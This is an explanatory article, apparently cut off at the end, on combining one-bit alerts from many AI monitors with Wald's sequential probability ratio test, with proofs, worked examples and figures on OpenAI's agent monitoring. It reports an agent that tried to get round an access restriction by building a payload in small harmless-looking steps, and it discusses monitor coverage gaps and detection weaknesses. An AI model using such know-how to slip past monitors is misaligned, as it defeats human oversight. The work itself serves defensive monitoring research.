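# The sequential probability ratio test on one-bit alerts from many AI monitors

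## AI monitors, alerts and the test that combines them

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a statistical method for deciding between two explanations of a stream of data. Each new observation adds to or subtracts from a running total of evidence, and the test stops once the total is large enough in either direction to keep the risk of error within agreed limits. Abraham Wald published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It grew out of quality control in manufacturing, where an inspector who tests items from a batch one by one can pass a very good batch or reject a very bad one early, and keeps sampling only when the evidence is unclear. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

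A similar problem now faces people who oversee AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running code and using tools. The *Technical primer* (2026) of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies advanced AI, describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and to trigger automated safeguards or human review. A developer running many monitors at once needs a rule for combining their output and a rule for when to stop watching and act. Waiting gives a misbehaving agent more time, and a hasty alarm wastes investigators' time. Wald's test is the natural candidate, but the theorem behind it assumes much cleaner data than AI monitors produce.

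### From an agent's action to a decision

An agent acts, for example by opening a file, running a command or sending a request over a network. A monitor, which is a model or classifier that looks for signs of a specified problem, reads some record of this activity and gives it a score. Time is divided into windows. In each window, every monitor compares its score with a threshold and either sends an alert, which is a one-bit message, or sends nothing. A link carries the alert to the fusion centre, the process that receives all the alerts and decides whether to raise an alarm, give the all-clear or keep watching.

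*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives a notation for the first part of the chain. An interaction at step t is a triple X(t) of the prompt, the model's response and any feedback from a user or tool. The score S(t) is a function of X(t) and the earlier record. An alarm is a stopping time, the first step at which some statistic computed from the scores so far exceeds a chosen level. With many monitors, monitor i has its own score S(i,t) and threshold c(i), and it sends a 1 if S(i,t) reaches c(i). The fusion centre cannot distinguish a score just over the threshold from one far above it, because both arrive as a 1.

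Engineers studied this problem in networks of physical sensors long before AI monitors existed. *Asymptotic Optimality Theory For Decentralized Sequential Multihypothesis Testing Problems*, a 2010 paper, describes the usual setting, in which sensors at scattered sites observe raw data and send the fusion centre short messages from a finite list. The fusion centre generally cannot see the raw data. *Decentralized Sequential Hypothesis Testing using Asynchronous Communication* (Fellouris, 2009) cuts each message to one bit and lets each sensor transmit at irregular times, whereas most earlier schemes required all sensors to transmit at the same times. When monitors do work synchronously, a window without an alert is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, provided the fusion centre can distinguish a monitor that had nothing to send from one whose alert was lost.

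### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Some of these agents can reach company systems and inspect the code for their own safeguards. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, gives the main figures. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session after it ends, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use, and assigns a category and severity level within 30 minutes. In five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of individual agent runs) and left less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them while OpenAI's testers were trying to provoke the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. A researcher who works on the system has added that in practice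 several different monitors, including older models, check every trajectory.

Coverage looks less complete in a later estimate. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside evaluators found 99.2% of traffic from OpenAI's internal Codex coding agents was eligible for monitoring, but only 75% to 94% of agentic traffic from the company's strongest models was.

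The basic ingredients therefore exist (several monitors per agent, rare alerts, and a point where someone decides), but the match is imperfect. OpenAI's monitor reports a category and a severity, which is more than one bit. A fusion centre can discard the extra detail, so a well-designed test on richer reports should do at least as well as one on bare alerts. The bigger difference is that companies tend to put monitors in series. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Companies do this because of cost. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that running the most capable monitors on all traffic is very expensive, so developers often apply cheap ones broadly and keep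 the strong ones for riskier activity. A later stage may never see a case that an earlier stage did not flag, whereas in the parallel arrangement every monitor contributes to the total in every window.

In the series design, little human attention is available at the last stage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which describes the layered pipelines at AI labs, puts the number of cases that reach human reviewers at tens per week. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in five months are consistent with this, at about 45 a week.

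According to Tarre, OpenAI cannot yet measure with confidence how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had reported separately, but this is weak evidence, since employees report only what they happen to notice. Lacking a reliable miss rate is a serious problem for a probability ratio test, because the test needs the probability of an alert when something is wrong.

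### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

The test compares two hypotheses about the agent, H0 for ordinary behaviour and H1 for the specified problem. For a monitor that looks for stolen credentials, H0 might be "the agent is repairing a login page, as its user asked" and H1 "the agent is copying passwords to an outside server". The hypotheses can also concern whether the agent's answer will be correct. *E-valuator* (2025) tests at each step whether an agent's run will end in a correct or an incorrect answer, using only a verifier's scores for the run so far.

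A false alarm is a decision for H1 when H0 is true, as when the fusion centre raises an alarm over the agent that was repairing the login page. A miss is a decision for H0 when H1 is true, such as an all-clear for the agent that was copying passwords. The error budget sets the highest probability of each that the developer will tolerate, alpha for false alarms and beta for misses. These limits apply to the final decision, so a single monitor can have much higher error rates than the budget allows, as long as the combined evidence is good enough.

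One of OpenAI's cases shows why combining evidence over time matters. An agent that hit an "Access is denied" error tried to get round the restriction and, as Tarre reports, at one point put a payload together in small steps that each looked fairly harmless. A rule that judges each step alone is weak against this, but a running total can still grow if each step makes an alert even slightly more probable than ordinary work does.

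### What one alert is worth

A single monitor might send an alert with probability 0.001 per window under H0 and 0.01 under H1. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under H1 divided by its probability under H0. This is 0.01/0.001 = 10 for an alert and 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, for a silent window. Likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so two alerts together are 100 times as probable under H1 as under H0. How probable H1 itself is also depends on how common misbehavior is. If only one agent in a million misbehaves, H0 is still about 10,000 times as probable as H1 after two alerts.

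The test uses the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because sums are easier to track than products. An alert adds log 10 = 2.303 to the total and a silent window subtracts 0.00905, so it takes about 250 silent windows from the same monitor to cancel one alert.

Kullback-Leibler information is the average log-likelihood ratio gained per observation when one of the hypotheses is true. It determines how fast evidence builds up. Under H1, the monitor's average gain per window is 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141. Under H0, it is 0.001 × 2.303 − 0.999 × 0.00905 = −0.0067, so the total log-likelihood ratio drifts towards H0 at 0.0067 per window. Evidence for a real problem therefore accumulates about twice as fast as evidence for its absence.

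This addition assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed. Identically distributed means that the probabilities stay the same from one window to the next, so a probability of 0.001 in the first hour is still 0.001 next month. Independent means that, under a given hypothesis, one alert does not change the chance of another. Suppose a harmless agent retries the same blocked command ten times and the monitor sends ten alerts. The alerts all come from one event, but a test that assumes independence counts them as ten pieces of evidence and reaches a likelihood ratio of ten billion.

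Xie argues that language-model systems routinely break the assumption because users adapt their prompts to earlier responses, tools create feedback loops, and model updates shift the distribution of outputs. *E-valuator* avoids part of this problem by using the probability of the whole sequence of scores under each hypothesis, which includes the dependence between steps. This keeps the likelihood ratio valid but requires learning a far more complicated distribution. Dependence between monitors, which may share blind spots, is a further problem.

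### The test as a procedure

With these pieces the SPRT is short enough to write out in full.

1. Choose alpha and beta. Compute a lower boundary a = log(beta/(1 − alpha)) and an upper boundary b = log((1 − beta)/alpha).
2. Start the total at zero.
3. After each window, add the log-likelihood ratio of everything the monitors did in it, alerts and silences alike.
4. If the total is at or above b, raise the alarm. If it is at or below a, give the all-clear. Otherwise watch for another window and return to step 3.

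*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same boundaries for a related task, checking whether a new version of an AI agent has become worse. The observations are passes and failures in repeated trials, H0 is a pass rate of at least some value θ, and H1 is a pass rate of at most θ − δ. Every trial takes time and money, so stopping early is useful. A conventional test fixes the number of trials in advance, about 109 in the paper's example, and runs them all even if the first thirty already make the answer clear.

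The boundaries come from comparing how probable the alerts are under H1 and H0. Whenever the test raises an alarm, the total is at least b, so the record of alerts up to that moment is at least e^b times as probable under H1 as under H0. Summing over every record that ends in an alarm shows that the probability of an alarm is also at least e^b times as high under H1 as under H0. The probability under H1 cannot exceed 1, so the false-alarm probability cannot exceed e^(−b), which is alpha/(1 − beta). The same argument at the other boundary limits the probability of a miss to beta/(1 − alpha). *AgentAssay* gives the limits as alpha and beta, which is slightly too strong, but the difference hardly matters when both are small.

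### Twenty monitors

In this example, twenty monitors of this kind watch the same agent, and their alerts are independent. Each monitor has an alert probability of 0.001 per window under H0 and 0.01 under H1. The target error rates are alpha = 0.001 and beta = 0.01, which give an upper boundary of log 990 = 6.898 and a lower boundary of log(0.01/0.999) = −4.604. Each window's contribution to the log-likelihood ratio depends only on how many monitors send an alert in it.

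| Alerts in the window | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.02% | 81.79% | −0.181 |
| 1 | 1.96% | 16.52% | +2.131 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 1.59% | +4.442 |

Suppose single alerts arrive in windows 5, 9, 14, 20 and 23. The total is 1.41 after the first alert, then 2.99, 4.40 and 5.63 after the next three, falling slightly in each window without an alert. The fifth alert raises it to 7.40, past the upper boundary, and the fusion centre raises the alarm in window 23. Three alerts are never enough, because the total reaches only 6.75 even if all three arrive in the first window. Four are enough if they all arrive within the first twelve windows.

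If no monitor sends an alert, the total reaches the lower boundary in window 26 and the fusion centre gives the all-clear. The chance of 26 windows without an alert is 59% for a harmless agent and 0.5% for an agent with the problem, so this case alone accounts for about half of the miss probability the test allows. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 24 windows on average under H1 and about 34 under H0.

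These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on a real system. A developer who repeats the test also needs to consider the total number of false alarms. With a separate test for each of ten million trajectories, an alpha of 0.001 would permit around 10,000 false alarms, ten times the number of moderate alerts OpenAI recorded in five months. That alpha suits a decision about one long-running agent much better than a decision about every session in a large company.

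Alerts in the example are sparse in time. The twenty monitors together produce about one every 50 windows under H0 and one every 5 under H1, so most windows have no alerts even when the agent is misbehaving. Alerts can also be sparse across monitors, when only a few of them can detect the problem. An agent that leaks data through network requests might trigger alerts from the two monitors that read network logs but none from the eighteen that read code. The example leaves out this second kind of sparsity, since the alert probability rises tenfold for all twenty monitors under H1. If it rose for only two, the fusion centre would still count the absence of alerts from the other eighteen as evidence that the agent is harmless.

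## What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

By Wald's approximation, the test on twenty monitors takes about 24 windows on average when the agent has the problem. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, showed that no other rule can be faster on average than the SPRT without making more errors. Their result covers, for instance, rules that give recent alerts more weight and rules that stop after any three alerts in a row.

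Their theorem concerns two fully specified hypotheses, H0 and H1, and observations that are independent and identically distributed under each. Let S be any SPRT, and let T be any other test whose false-alarm probability and miss probability are both no larger than those of S. Write E0(N) and E1(N) for the average number of observations a test takes under H0 and under H1. Then

E0(N) for S ≤ E0(N) for T, and E1(N) for S ≤ E1(N) for T.

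Both inequalities hold at once, so no test with the same error rates can reach its verdict on misbehaving agents sooner, on average, by taking longer over harmless ones. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call the result unexpectedly strong because one would expect such a trade-off. The result also means that a developer who has settled on the error rates does not need to know how common misbehaviour is to pick the fastest test.

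An "observation" is all the data that arrives between two chances to stop. In the example, it is the twenty bits from one window, so the theorem compares the SPRT with other tests that also decide at the ends of windows. *Optimal Group-Sequential Tests with Groups of Random Size* (2021) extends the result to groups whose size varies at random, provided the sizes all follow the same distribution. That would cover a system in which a few monitors are offline in any given window, as long as the outages are unrelated to what the agent is doing.

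### Why no other test is faster on average

Wald had already argued for the test's efficiency when he introduced it, but, as *Testing randomness* (2019) recounts, he ignored the possibility that the total jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. The 1948 proof removes that gap by way of a different problem, in which observations cost money. Suppose H0 has prior probability π, a false alarm costs v, a miss costs w and each observation costs c. The expected total cost of a test is then

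π·v·alpha + (1 − π)·w·beta + c·[π·E0(N) + (1 − π)·E1(N)].

These penalties drop out at the end of the proof, so none of them appears in the theorem. *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), from the same lecture course, gives the full argument.

At any moment, if H0 has probability π, the decision maker can declare H1 at an expected loss of πv, declare H0 at an expected loss of (1 − π)w, or take another observation, which adds c to the loss. For a fixed test, the expected loss is a straight line in π. The lowest expected loss achievable by taking another observation is the lower envelope of many such lines, so it is a concave curve. When π is close to 0 or 1, stopping has the lower expected loss, because the answer is nearly certain and another observation still adds c. A concave curve that starts and ends above the expected loss from stopping can be below it only on a single interval in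 the middle. The rule with the lowest expected loss is therefore to continue while π lies in that interval and to stop when it leaves.

After each observation, the decision maker updates the probability of H0 and faces the same problem again, with the same prices and with future data that behave as before. Money already spent makes no difference, so the interval is the same after every observation. The updated probability of H0 is π/(π + (1 − π)r), where π is the probability before any observations and r is the likelihood ratio so far. This probability falls as r rises, so fixed limits on it are also fixed limits on r, and a rule with fixed limits on r is an SPRT.

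The argument also works in reverse. Given any SPRT, one can find prices that make it the cheapest test, and can do so with π as close to 0 as one likes, or as close to 1. Now take a rival T with error probabilities no larger than those of S. Since S is the cheapest test, T costs at least as much in total. T does not spend more on errors, so it must spend at least as much on observations:

π·[E0(N) for T − E0(N) for S] + (1 − π)·[E1(N) for T − E1(N) for S] ≥ 0.

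As π goes to 0, only the second bracket is left, so T is no faster under H1, and the same holds under H0 because only the first bracket is left as π goes to 1.

The original paper had gaps, including a circular argument that Skibinsky (1963) pointed out in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Proving that the rule is optimal requires knowing that it always stops, but the obvious proof that it always stops assumes that it is optimal. Skibinsky repaired this in the same notes, and the theorem stands. Several people have since found shorter or simpler proofs. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality*, consider a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. They draw each possible test as a colouring of a grid of heads and tails, then recolour it piece by piece until it becomes the SPRT, without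 making the test worse at any step.

The proof relies on independence and identical distribution for its claim that the decision maker faces "the same problem again". If alert probabilities drifted from week to week, or if one alert made another more likely, the remaining problem would change after each window, and so would the best boundaries. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the limits on the error probabilities still hold for dependent data if the likelihood ratio is computed correctly, but the usual formula for the average length of the test does not.

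### Boundaries and average running time

The error rates satisfy alpha ≤ (1 − beta)·e^(−b) and beta ≤ (1 − alpha)·e^a, which follows from comparing how probable the alerts are under H1 and H0. Wald treated both inequalities as equalities, which is correct if the total always lands exactly on a boundary. Solving them gives the boundaries used in the example, b = log((1 − beta)/alpha) = 6.90 and a = log(beta/(1 − alpha)) = −4.60.

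The average running time comes from a second result, Wald's identity, under which the average total at stopping equals the average number of observations multiplied by the average gain per observation. This isn't obvious, because the test uses the data to decide when to stop. It holds because the decision to take observation j depends only on the earlier observations, so observation j, when taken, still contributes its ordinary average.

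Under H1 the test ends near b with probability 1 − beta and near a with probability beta. The average gain is the Kullback-Leibler information, 0.01407 for one monitor in one window. So

E1(N) ≈ [(1 − beta)·b + beta·a] / 0.01407 = 6.783/0.01407 ≈ 482 monitor-windows,

or 24.1 windows with twenty monitors. Under H0 the average total at stopping is −4.593 and the drift is −0.00674, which gives 682 monitor-windows, or 34.1 windows. When the error budget is small, both figures are close to the distance to the correct boundary divided by the information per observation. The all-clear takes longer although its boundary is nearer, because silence is such weak evidence.

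A fixed-size test needs about 1,450 monitor-windows to meet the same error limits. It would run for 73 windows and raise the alarm if there were seven or more alerts. By Wald's approximation, the SPRT needs on average a third as many monitor-windows under H1 and just under half as many under H0. Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes reductions of 50% or more as common.

### When one alert covers a third of the distance

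The approximation assumes that the total lands exactly on the boundary, which it does for some data. If a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 under H0 and 2/3 under H1, each toss either doubles or halves the likelihood ratio. With boundaries at 16 and 1/16, the ratio cannot overshoot either one, so both error probabilities are exactly 1/17.

By contrast, one alert from an AI monitor adds 2.303 to the total, a third of the distance from zero to the upper boundary. If the total is 6.8 when another alert arrives, it rises to around 9. The amount by which the total passes a boundary is called the overshoot. At the lower boundary, the overshoot is never more than 0.18, because a window with no alerts subtracts only that much.

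Overshoot makes false alarms rarer than the budget allows. If the total is 9 when the alarm is raised, the record is some 8,000 times as probable under H1 as under H0, while the budget required a ratio of only 990. An exercise in *The sequential probability ratio test* shows that if no observation can multiply the likelihood ratio by more than K, the true false-alarm probability lies between 1/K of Wald's limit and the limit itself. For a fusion centre that read the bits one at a time and could stop after any of them, K would be 10, and the true probability would lie between about 0.01% and 0.1%.

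For one-bit data, we can compute exact values instead of a range. Pabbaraju and colleagues credit the statistician Girshick with exact results for yes/no data in 1946, but a short recursion is enough here. After n windows with k alerts in all, the total is 2.3116k − 0.1810n, so the pair (n, k) describes the state of the test. The recursion starts with all the probability at k = 0. In each window, it spreads the probability over 0, 1, 2 or more new alerts according to the binomial distribution for twenty monitors. It then removes the probability that has reached either boundary, counting it as alarms at the upper boundary and all-clears at the lower one, and repeats until almost none is left. Running the recursion once with the H0 alert probability and once with the H1 probability gives the true error rates and running times.

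| | Budget and Wald's approximation | Exact, upper boundary 6.90 | Exact, upper boundary 6.10 | Fixed test, 73 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm probability | 0.100% | 0.042% | 0.098% | 0.079% |
| Miss probability | 1.00% | 0.91% | 0.91% | 0.96% |
| Average windows under H1 | 24.1 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 73 |
| Average windows under H0 | 34.1 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 73 |

With Wald's boundaries, the test's false-alarm rate is less than half the allowed rate, and the test takes 17% longer to catch a misbehaving agent than the approximation predicts. Most of the extra time comes from the test being more accurate than required. Any test with its error rates of 0.042% and 0.91% must average at least 544 monitor-windows under H1, and this one averages 564.

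This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the SPRT with tests that match its actual error rates of 0.042% and 0.91%. A test that only has to stay within the limits of 0.1% and 1% can be faster, and the one with its upper boundary at 6.10, which is also an SPRT, is faster. It raises the alarm on three alerts if they all arrive within the first four windows, and on four alerts if they arrive within the first seventeen, whereas the original test needed four within the first twelve.

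Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, found a milder version of the same effect when he ran Wald's test on records from an e-mail marketing experiment. Of the customers who got the e-mail, 1.25% bought something and 18.28% visited the site, against 0.57% and 10.62% of those who did not get it. Across nominal error rates from 10% down to 0.01%, the test took 2% to 14% more observations than the theoretical minimum, and its false-alarm rate was 77% to 82% of the nominal one. There too, most of the excess came from the difference between realised and nominal error rates. The overshoot is smaller because each step is smaller, with a purchase adding only about 0.79 to the total. Monitors whose alerts are rare and highly informative will overshoot more than the test did on either purchases or visits.

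### Correcting the overshoot

In *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) object that the standard boundaries guarantee neither the error budget nor the optimal sample size, although they are widely used and built into at least two software packages. Wald's boundaries do guarantee that the two error probabilities add up to no more than alpha + beta, so at most one of them can exceed its limit. Using 1/alpha and beta as limits on the likelihood ratio keeps both error probabilities within budget but makes the test even more cautious.

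Their correction works on the running likelihood ratio. Under H0 the ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step, which limits its chance of ever reaching 1/alpha to alpha. Exceeding 1/alpha has no further effect, since the alarm goes off once the ratio reaches it. So they cap the ratio at 1/alpha, which lowers its expected value below 1. They then multiply the next factor by a "boosting" number slightly above 1, choosing the largest number that keeps the expected value of the capped ratio at or below 1. The boosted test never stops later than the original, and its false-alarm probability is still at most alpha. For normally distributed data and a test that can only raise alarms, boosting reduced the number of observations by between 3.4% and 11.8%, with larger reductions where each observation carried more evidence. They extend the method to tests that can also give an all-clear by running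 a second, inverted test of H1 alongside the first.

The method works less well on one-bit data. In an example based on election audits, Fischer and Ramdas found only a small gain, because each ballot moves the total so little that it barely overshoots. Each alert moves the total more, so there is more overshoot to recover. With an all-clear boundary, however, the expected value can jump as the boosting number grows, in which case no boosting number uses up the slack exactly.

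They also advise against boosting when you can compute the exact boundaries, as in the twenty-monitor example. A few trials of the recursion are enough to find 6.10, which cuts the average delay under H1 by 10%. The recursion requires known alert probabilities that are the same in every window. Boosting needs only the H0 distribution of the next factor given the past to guarantee alpha, so it still works if the fusion centre changes its model of the misbehaviour along the way. For the simplest normal problem, Fischer and Ramdas found that an older set of approximations by Siegmund needs even fewer observations than their own method.

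### No limit on the longest run

The theorem is about the average length of a run, and a single run can last much longer. *The sequential probability ratio test* proves that the chance of an SPRT still running after n observations shrinks at least geometrically, but no n is large enough to rule it out. In the example, about 3% of runs, for harmless and misbehaving agents alike, are still undecided at window 73, when the fixed test would have finished. A developer who needs an answer by a deadline has to cut the test off and decide from the total at that point, which changes both error rates. The recursion can include the cut-off, so these changes are easy to work out beforehand.

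The theorem compares the SPRT only with tests that use the same data. If each monitor has already reduced a detailed score to one bit, the theorem shows how best to use the bits, but not how well a test using the original scores could perform.

### Agents between the two hypotheses

Both averages in the theorem assume that one of the two hypotheses is exactly right. Suppose each monitor sends an alert with probability 0.0039, between the 0.001 of H0 and the 0.01 of H1, which could happen if a harmless agent is doing unusual work or the problem is milder than H1 assumes. At this probability, the gain from alerts and the loss from silences cancel on average, so the total has no drift and reaches a boundary only by chance fluctuation. Ignoring overshoot, which makes it longer, the average time is the product of the two boundary distances divided by the variance per observation, or 4.604 × 6.898/0.0208,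 which is about 1,520 monitor-windows. The fixed test needs 1,450, so the sequential test is slower here, although it is three times as fast when one of its hypotheses is true.

The Kiefer-Weiss problem, posed in 1957, is to find the test that minimises the largest average running time over all possible alert probabilities while keeping the error probabilities at the two hypotheses within budget. Lorden's 2-SPRT is a practical answer. It picks an alert probability between the two hypothesised values and runs two one-sided tests at once, one that can reject H0 in favour of the middle value and one that can reject H1 in favour of it. The first test to finish determines the decision. With a well-chosen middle value, the largest average running time approaches the minimum possible as the error budget shrinks.

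Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, compute the solution numerically for yes/no data. They fix a middle value and a last permitted observation, find the decision with the lowest expected loss there, and then work backwards, comparing at each point the expected loss from stopping with that from taking one more observation. Then they adjust the middle value until the resulting test runs longest on average at that value. The search found such a value in every case they tried, though they doubt that anyone will prove it always must. When the middle value lies between the two hypotheses, the resulting tests have a maximum length, which also solves the problem of endless runs. However, these tests take longer on average than the SPRT at H0 and H1.

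### Citing the theorem for ranges

*AgentAssay*, a framework that tests whether a new version of an AI agent has become worse, applies Wald and Wolfowitz's result for two exact hypotheses to hypotheses that are ranges. It defines H0 as a pass rate of at least θ and H1 as a pass rate of at most θ − δ, but computes the likelihood ratio from the end points, θ and θ − δ. It then cites Wald and Wolfowitz for the claim that the test minimises the average number of trials under each hypothesis.

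The error limits also hold for the ranges, because an agent that passes more often than θ is less likely to be failed than one that passes exactly θ of the time. Fischer and Ramdas prove the matching result for their boosted test. The claim about speed does not extend to the ranges. In the paper's own example, θ = 0.90, δ = 0.10, alpha = 0.05 and beta = 0.10. Each pass moves the total by −0.118 and the lower boundary is at −2.25, so the SPRT needs 20 trials to accept an agent that never fails. A rival test could accept any agent that passes its first 11 trials and put all others through a very long fixed test. It would accept the perfect agent in 11 trials and still stay within the 10% limit, because an agent with a pass rate of 0.80 passes 11 in a row with probability 8.6%. Its runs would be much longer than the SPRT's at pass rates of exactly 0.90 and 0.80, the only two where the theorem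 applies. Between the two, at a pass rate of about 0.855, the SPRT averages at least 80 trials.

The trial counts in that example also need correcting. *AgentAssay* gives the sequential test an average of 52 trials for an agent with a pass rate of 0.90 and 34 for one at 0.80, but its own formulas give 54 for both. It gives 109 trials for the fixed test, but the formula it cites gives 190 and is meant for comparing two estimated pass rates. The usual approximation for testing one pass rate against a fixed threshold gives about 101. Compared with that, the sequential test saves about 46% of the trials at either pass rate, rather than the 52% and 69% reported in the paper.

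*AgentAssay* reports a much larger saving, 78%, in its experiments. Agents with true pass rates well outside the two end points would explain this, since a perfect agent needs 20 trials where the fixed test needs 101.

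## Alerts from a fixed score threshold

In the simplest design, a monitor sends a 1 if the current window's score reaches a fixed cut-off c, and a 0 otherwise. It keeps no record of earlier windows, so even fifty consecutive scores just below c raise no alert. If the scores are independent and identically distributed under each hypothesis, so are the bits, and each bit is a 1 with probability p0 under H0 and p1 under H1.

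Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem therefore applies to the bits, so the SPRT is optimal among tests that use only the bits. A test on the scores themselves could be faster, by an amount that depends mostly on where the developer sets the threshold.

### How much evidence a bit can hold

In the running example, every alert has a likelihood ratio of 10, but the scores that trigger alerts can have very different ratios. A score just past the cut-off might be 3 times as probable under H1 as under H0, and a score far past it 300 times as probable. The alert's ratio of 10 is the average of the ratios for all scores that trigger an alert, weighted by how often each score occurs in ordinary work.

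This averaging can lose information but cannot add it. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which states that no processing of data can increase the Kullback-Leibler information in it. To prove this for one-bit alerts, let r be the likelihood ratio of a score. The information per window under H1 is the average of r log r over ordinary windows. Since r log r is a convex function, replacing the separate values of r by their average cannot raise the result. The same argument with −log r covers H0. The bit keeps all the information only if r is constant across the scores that trigger an alert and constant across those that do not.

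If a one-bit alert keeps a tenth of the information in the score, the test takes about ten times as long, and lowering the allowed error rates does not remove this slowdown. For this reason, Li, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Decentralized Sequential Composite Hypothesis Test Based on One-Bit Communication*, call sending one quantised bit at fixed intervals "strictly suboptimal" and prefer sensors that accumulate evidence before they send anything.

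### A small shift in a Gaussian score

Suppose a monitor's score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and mean 0 under H0 and a small number δ under H1. The full score then carries δ²/2 of information per window. To find how much the one-bit alert carries, let f(c) be the density of the score at the cut-off c, and let p be the alert probability under H0.

1. Moving the whole distribution up by δ pushes a slice of probability of about f(c)·δ across the cut-off, so p1 − p0 ≈ f(c)·δ.
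2. When two alert probabilities are close together, the Kullback-Leibler information between them is about (p1 − p0)²/(2p(1 − p)).
3. The bit therefore carries about f(c)²δ²/(2p(1 − p)). Dividing by δ²/2 gives the fraction kept, f(c)²/(p(1 − p)).

At the median, f(c)² is 1/(2π) and p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the fraction is 2/π.

| Share of ordinary windows with an alert | Cut-off (standard deviations above the mean) | Information kept | Windows needed, relative to full scores |
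|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 1.28 | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 1% | 2.33 | 7% | 14 times |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1% | 88 times |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.2% | 640 times |

The fraction falls so quickly because a small shift changes the bit only in windows where the score was already close to the cut-off c, and such windows are very rare when c is as high as 3.09 standard deviations.

The same expression appears in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019), a study of how well one can estimate the mean of a distribution from a single bit per sample. For a normal distribution, f²/(F(1 − F)), where F is the probability of a score below the cut-off, falls steadily as the cut-off moves away from the centre. Even with the best cut-off, estimating the mean from bits takes π/2, or about 1.57, times as many samples as estimating it from the full data. In estimation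 nobody knows the centre beforehand, so the encoders need one round of feedback to find it. A test between two known hypotheses is easier in this respect, because the developer can work out the cut-off in advance.

The information an alert keeps also depends on the shape of the score's distribution. If the score has a double-exponential (Laplace) distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, a cut-off at the median loses no information about a small shift, but one that alerts on 1% of ordinary windows keeps only 1% of the information. The table still applies to a raw score that is not Gaussian, such as a probability between 0 and 1, if some increasing function of the score is Gaussian under both hypotheses, because applying that function to both the score and the cut-off leaves the alerts unchanged.

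If the scores of the twenty monitors in the running example were Gaussian, alert probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 would correspond to a shift of 0.76 standard deviations in the mean score. Under H1, the full score would carry 0.292 nats of information per window, while the alert bit carries 0.0141, about 5% as much. By Wald's approximation, a test on the scores would need about 23 monitor-windows to catch a misbehaving agent, compared with 482 for the test on alerts.

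### Problems that show as rare extreme scores

A different kind of score reverses these results. Suppose a monitor looks for a company's secret keys in outgoing traffic. Its score jumps to an extreme value when it finds a match for a key, which happens in 0.1% of ordinary windows and in 1% of windows when the agent is leaking keys. In all other windows, the score has the same distribution under both hypotheses. The alert probabilities are again 0.001 and 0.01, but now a cut-off just below the extreme value loses no information, because the likelihood ratio is 10 for every score above it and 0.991 for every score below it. A cut-off at the median would alert on 50% of ordinary windows and 50.45% of leaking ones, and would keep only 0.3% of the information.

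A developer therefore cannot work out how much a cut-off wastes from the alert rates alone, because the same pair of rates can occur with a loss of 95% or with no loss.

Communications engineers had a rule of thumb that reducing a received signal to one bit is equivalent to losing two decibels of power, which is the factor 2/π again. Koch and Lapidoth (2012), in *At Low SNR Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better*, showed that this loss comes from putting the cut-off in the centre. If the sender concentrates its power in rare, strong pulses and the receiver uses a high cut-off, the loss disappears in the limit as the pulses become rarer and stronger. The loss remains if a limit on peak power forces every signal to be weak.

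For Gaussian noise, even large shifts remain far from the limit. The best single cut-off keeps about 64% of the information under H1 when the score shifts by three standard deviations, and about 73% when it shifts by ten. For Gaussian shifts of ordinary size, a one-bit alert with a well-placed cut-off therefore keeps roughly two thirds of the information, and larger losses come from a poorly placed cut-off.

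Pensia, Jog and Loh (2022) proved in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* that, with the best quantisation rule, limits on communication raise the number of samples needed to test between two hypotheses by at most a logarithmic factor. Some tests do need that many. The guarantee does not extend to identifying the right one of M hypotheses, where the number of samples needed grows with log M for full data but can grow with M itself for short messages. One bit per window is therefore much better suited to testing whether a specified problem is present than to identifying which of a hundred problems is present.

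### Choosing the cut-off

The fraction f(c)²/(p(1 − p)) holds for small shifts. For a shift of any size, the developer can compute the Kullback-Leibler information of the bit directly. This takes a sample of scores from ordinary work and another from staged or known cases of the problem. For each candidate cut-off, the two samples give estimates of p0 and p1, and from these

information under H1 = p1·log(p1/p0) + (1 − p1)·log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

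The information under H0 is the same expression with p0 and p1 exchanged. The cut-off that maximises the information under H1 is best for catching a misbehaving agent quickly, and the one that maximises the information under H0 is best for clearing a harmless agent quickly. The two cut-offs usually differ. The numbers for a Gaussian score that shifts by three standard deviations are as follows.

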